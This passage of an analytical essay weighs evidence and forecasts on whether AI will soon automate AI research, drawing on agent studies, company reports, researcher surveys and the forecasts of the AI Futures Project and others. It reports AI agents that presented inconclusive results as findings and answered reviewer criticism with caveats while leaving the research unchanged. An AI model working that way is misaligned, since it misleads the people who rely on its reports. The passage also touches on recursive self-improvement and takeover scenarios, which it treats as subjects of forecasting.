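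Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents a more open-ended task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for chips to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions then graded the results.

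The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' early ideas were close to those of the human researchers. They then tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results that proved little, and presented these as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. These reviewers never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

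The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The sample was also tiny, at two papers. But the results were bad enough that mild bias wouldn't explain them, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune 2026) reports that a manuscript written by an AI system, The AI Scientist, passed the first round of ordinary peer review at a workshop of a major conference. However, the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the team submitted three manuscripts, one of which passed. If each had a 70% chance of passing, at least one would have passed 97% of the time.

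These tests measure the models of mid-2026, and the mathematical proofs of that autumn are a reason not to assume that invention is out of reach. But a computer can often check a proof step by step, while a new training method can be evaluated only through experiments that are expensive and depend partly on luck. In both studies, the models failed largely through poor judgement about such experiments, such as when to distrust a result or give up on a plan. Reasoning training gets little feedback on these decisions because no program can grade them quickly.

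### What the companies report

AI companies can see how AI affects their own research, although they have reasons to overstate or understate the effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole at Google DeepMind, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

It isn't strange that AI can do a lot of the work without speeding it up much. Take Anthropic's figure of 26%. If AI finished that share instantly and people took as long as ever over the rest, a project would take 74% of the original time:

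1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35× faster

If 90% of the work is automated, the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up, and at 99% it gives a hundredfold one. Most of the acceleration would come only when little human work was left, so a small effect in 2026 is weak evidence about what full automation would do. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that people spend no time checking the AI's work and that experiments finish as soon as the work on them does.

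A few weeks after the Google report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was a significant factor in the lab's better competitive position, and linked it to recent gains and faster releases of new models (Faridi 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). This seems to contradict the report, but "self-improvement" covers any technique by which AI helps to improve its successors, and humans could still be doing most of the work.

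Both statements could be true, because the report was about whether research had sped up and Kavukcuoglu was explaining where gains had come from. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab may need growing help from AI just to keep its pace. Naam cites Anthropic as saying that more powerful AI has been key to keeping pace. The report deserves more weight on whether research had sped up, because it describes an assessment of the lab's research, while the interview gave only an executive's general judgement. But neither source gives enough information for an outsider to calculate *r*.

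The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, which OpenAI says saved its researchers several weeks. That is impressive engineering, but applying an existing recipe to another model isn't a coding advance in the sense used here. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, though it rates the model as High for hacking and for biological and chemical risk.

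Anthropic said in June that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help, but that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. It also said that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. If the remaining advances are mostly better data, training tasks and agent software, AI could soon make many of them. If one of them is as important as the transformer, it may depend on the few decisions that people still make.

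## Surveys and forecasts by researchers

AI companies keep most of their training runs, failed experiments and internal models private, so people who have seen them may know things that published tests can't show. Anyone can also check a forecast with a date later, and some forecasters now have a long enough record to compare with what happened.

### What researchers thought scaling could do

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people to accompany a report by 24 experienced researchers. When asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

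Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents the 76% result as the view of all 475 respondents on large language models. But the question covered all current AI approaches, and respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body, so the 76% is probably a share of a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI.

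Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. As AAAI acknowledges, the leading models are currently too large and expensive for universities to develop, so most respondents probably had no inside knowledge of them. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists what the panel thought current systems lacked, including continual learning, long-term planning and a structured memory of past events. Sutton and other theoretical sceptics describe much the same gaps.

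Another answer in the survey now looks wrong. Of the people who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques, in which programs follow explicit logical rules, would have to make up at least half of the methods needed for human-level reasoning. Within two years, language models were finding proofs of famous conjectures, though symbolic programs checked many of these proofs.

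AI Impacts, a research group, asked a question closer to premise 2 in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It asked them to imagine that the past decade had brought only half as much of one input, such as research effort or training data, and to estimate how much less progress AI would have made. On average, they thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and less research effort or algorithmic progress the least. That favours scale, but the cuts weren't equally large. In an earlier round of the survey, "half" the fall in computing costs meant a fivefold fall instead of a twentyfold one, which makes computing four times as expensive, while half the research effort meant half as many researchers. Both surveys also predate the models of 2026.

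Someone can answer "unlikely" in the AAAI survey and still accept the growth argument, which allows for a few more advances. A respondent who thinks AGI needs one more invention has to give the same answer as one who thinks it needs fifty. Systems can also be dangerous before they reach AGI, as Mythos Preview's hacking skill shows. A more useful survey would ask whether existing methods could produce a specific harm with a hundred times as much compute.

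### Google DeepMind's four routes

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and later updated, describes a relatively broad consensus that today's standard training and use of models won't reach human-level AGI. The company's researchers largely agree, but they think developers may be able to close the gap by adding parts to current systems, such as continual learning, better memory and training in interactive environments. They call these additions evolutions of the current paradigm and reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture, which they consider nearly impossible to forecast.

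The researchers define AGI as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They see four routes from AGI to ASI: more scale, a paradigm shift, large groups of cooperating AI agents, and AI that improves AI. They think scale might be enough for this step, because a company that had AGI could run millions of fast copies of it. They are therefore more confident that scaling can turn AGI into ASI than that it can produce AGI.

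Their estimate of growth also includes new methods. They multiply cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms to get the yearly growth in effective compute:

**1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11**

They round this growth down to tenfold a year, which would give a thousandfold increase by the end of the decade. Better algorithms account for 45% of the yearly growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms stopped improving, three years of growth in hardware and spending would bring only about a 53-fold increase.

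*From AGI to ASI* attributes past algorithmic gains mostly to many small changes. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, however, two large changes accounted for most of the gain. The disagreement matters because many small improvements could continue at the same pace even if training runs stopped growing.

One of the report's seven possible bottlenecks is an "abstraction barrier", which might prevent AI systems from forming concepts that people don't already have. Suppose a developer trained a modern model on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. DeepMind's researchers think it highly improbable that the model would work out general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. They leave open whether current models have this limitation. Such a limitation could hold back superintelligence without making hacking much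 harder, since a hacker can do a lot of damage with existing concepts.

### The case for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

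Their main evidence is a study that METR carried out inside Anthropic. According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined score from many tests, compared with about 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR then guessed that by October 2026, AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed:

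**1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7**

On this estimate, AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which would put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

The study also bears on premise 2. METR considered changes in training compute, hiring, data and algorithms, and concluded that faster growth in compute couldn't explain the acceleration. But METR removed the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't check the conclusion that matters most here.

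The speed-up is uncertain too. 凤凰网 reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, its contribution would range from 1.08× to 2.5×, and at the low end it would hardly matter. Most of the tests also had clear goals and checkable answers, which suit current training methods.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the recent evidence into a date:

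| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up of research per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Use the full model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7× speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

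The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use recent figures from the same company. The full model gives the earliest date, but less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one that occurred below 4%. Keeping only the few simulated futures that match the new evidence makes sense if just the model's settings were wrong, but those futures may be poor guides to what happens next if the model itself is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but didn't reach a firm conclusion.

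This forecast relies less on scaling than it may seem to. The original model estimated how much effective compute an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had set that amount using METR's time horizons, although nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. In August they added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the model, better algorithms can make up for fewer chips.

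In February, two members of the group had also said they expected growth in training compute to slow. If it does, a date in 2027 depends on AI finding better methods fast enough to more than offset the slowdown.

### How the earlier forecasts did

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. Not all of its writers expected this timeline. Scott Alexander, one of them, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who led the project, considered 2027 the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median estimate was 2028.

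Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measures such as test scores had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July. Most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. This is a good record for such a specific scenario, but the average includes a large miss. They estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point.

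Nine months later, they estimated that the same quantity was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have grown extremely fast in 2026, as Anthropic's figures on automation suggest. But they also used different methods for the two estimates, and at least one estimate could be badly wrong.

Kokotajlo's medians have moved a lot as well. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the group's other posts give these dates:

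| When Kokotajlo made the forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

The change during 2026 was larger than the difference in dates, because replacing programmers is an easier milestone than replacing the best researchers. The group's forecasts have moved in both directions, probably in response to evidence, which is to its credit. But the median can shift by two years within a year, so it is not precise enough to distinguish 2027 from 2029.

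### Why another forecaster says 2040

Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo trace their disagreement mainly to whether AI could improve itself very far on a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, because he thinks the evidence doesn't yet justify much confidence in a feedback loop that runs through many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

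Kokotajlo agrees that current models need far too much data to learn, but expects automated researchers to fix this quickly. His forecast, the earlier of the two, therefore depends more on inventions that nobody has made yet. If the feedback loop from automated research stalls, progress depends much more on chips, data and human research, which is why Erdil's date is so much later.

The two forecasts overlap more than their headline dates suggest. Erdil, whose median is 2040, still gives a 20% chance that AI will outperform every human expert before 2029. Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027.

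In 2016, Paul Christiano gave a better than 10% chance of AGI without new ideas about intelligence. His view is now closer to Kokotajlo's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes a summary of Christiano's view that there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development.

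### A change of mind about scaling

Dwarkesh Patel's views show how the argument that AI will soon be dangerous has changed. The 2023 essay *Will scaling work* gave a 70% chance that scaling combined with better algorithms and hardware, rather than scaling alone, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptics were right about language models. For much of the next three years, Patel emphasised that models can't learn on the job as people do, and in early 2026 still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

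Patel (2026) now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason given in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, is the speed of progress in mathematics. Models could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, and in 2026 they solved famous open problems.

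Patel argues that AI research should suit these models even better. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter. Persistence and knowledge of many fields can therefore achieve a lot. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because several researchers had already recognised the value of attention.

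If that is right, some major advances may consist largely of combining existing ideas. But the transformer example relies on hindsight, since it leaves out the combinations that looked promising and failed. A new training method also needs experiments, which Sol and Fable 5 handled badly in Epoch AI's test. Patel's comparison explains why AI might find small improvements quickly, but it is less convincing for ideas that prove useful only at large scale.

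In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Patel hasn't concluded that existing models have everything they need, but has changed position on how soon AI could help supply what is missing. This change supports the conclusion that danger may be near, but not the claim that scale alone leads there.

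### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, warn against using progress on easily checked tasks to forecast progress on other work. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research have easily checked answers, and AI has improved rapidly on them. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on these tests and its performance on open-ended work, where people have to decide what is worth doing and whether a result means anything. Their evidence includes the two AI-written papers that expert reviewers rejected in a study Kapoor helped to lead. They plan to repeat this kind of study with newer models, which should show whether the gap is growing.

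They nevertheless expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take AI-driven research seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, described AI as a technology like electricity or the internet rather than a potential superintelligence. The newer essay calls advanced AI transformative, but this is at most a partial reversal, since they had already counted transformative inventions such as electricity as normal. They still think AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by its capabilities.

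That argument is more reassuring about jobs than about attacks. A hospital has to change its procedures and satisfy regulators before it can benefit from a new system, but a criminal group can use a hacking model as soon as it gets access. Hacking is also a task whose results can be checked, so Kapoor and colleagues would expect rapid progress there. Their view gives more reason to doubt forecasts that AI will choose its own research directions or run a long laboratory project.

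### Incentives and selection

Many of these forecasters have something at stake. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for an urgent pause in frontier AI development, and a date in 2027 strengthens their case. Kapoor and colleagues were announcing a new research organisation, whose agenda rests partly on the view that institutions will limit how fast AI changes society. Google DeepMind's researchers work for a company that sells AI, and many academics have built careers on methods that scaling could make less important. These interests are a reason to give more weight to the forecasters' evidence than to the dates they predict, though they don't prove that anyone is wrong.

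Selection may also skew professional forecasts towards early dates, even if every forecaster is honest, because people who think powerful AI is near are more likely to make a career of forecasting it. Forecasters also influence each other. Patel relies on the same METR study as the AI Futures Project and thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for help with significant parts of the essay. Agreement between Patel and the AI Futures Project is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasters would be.
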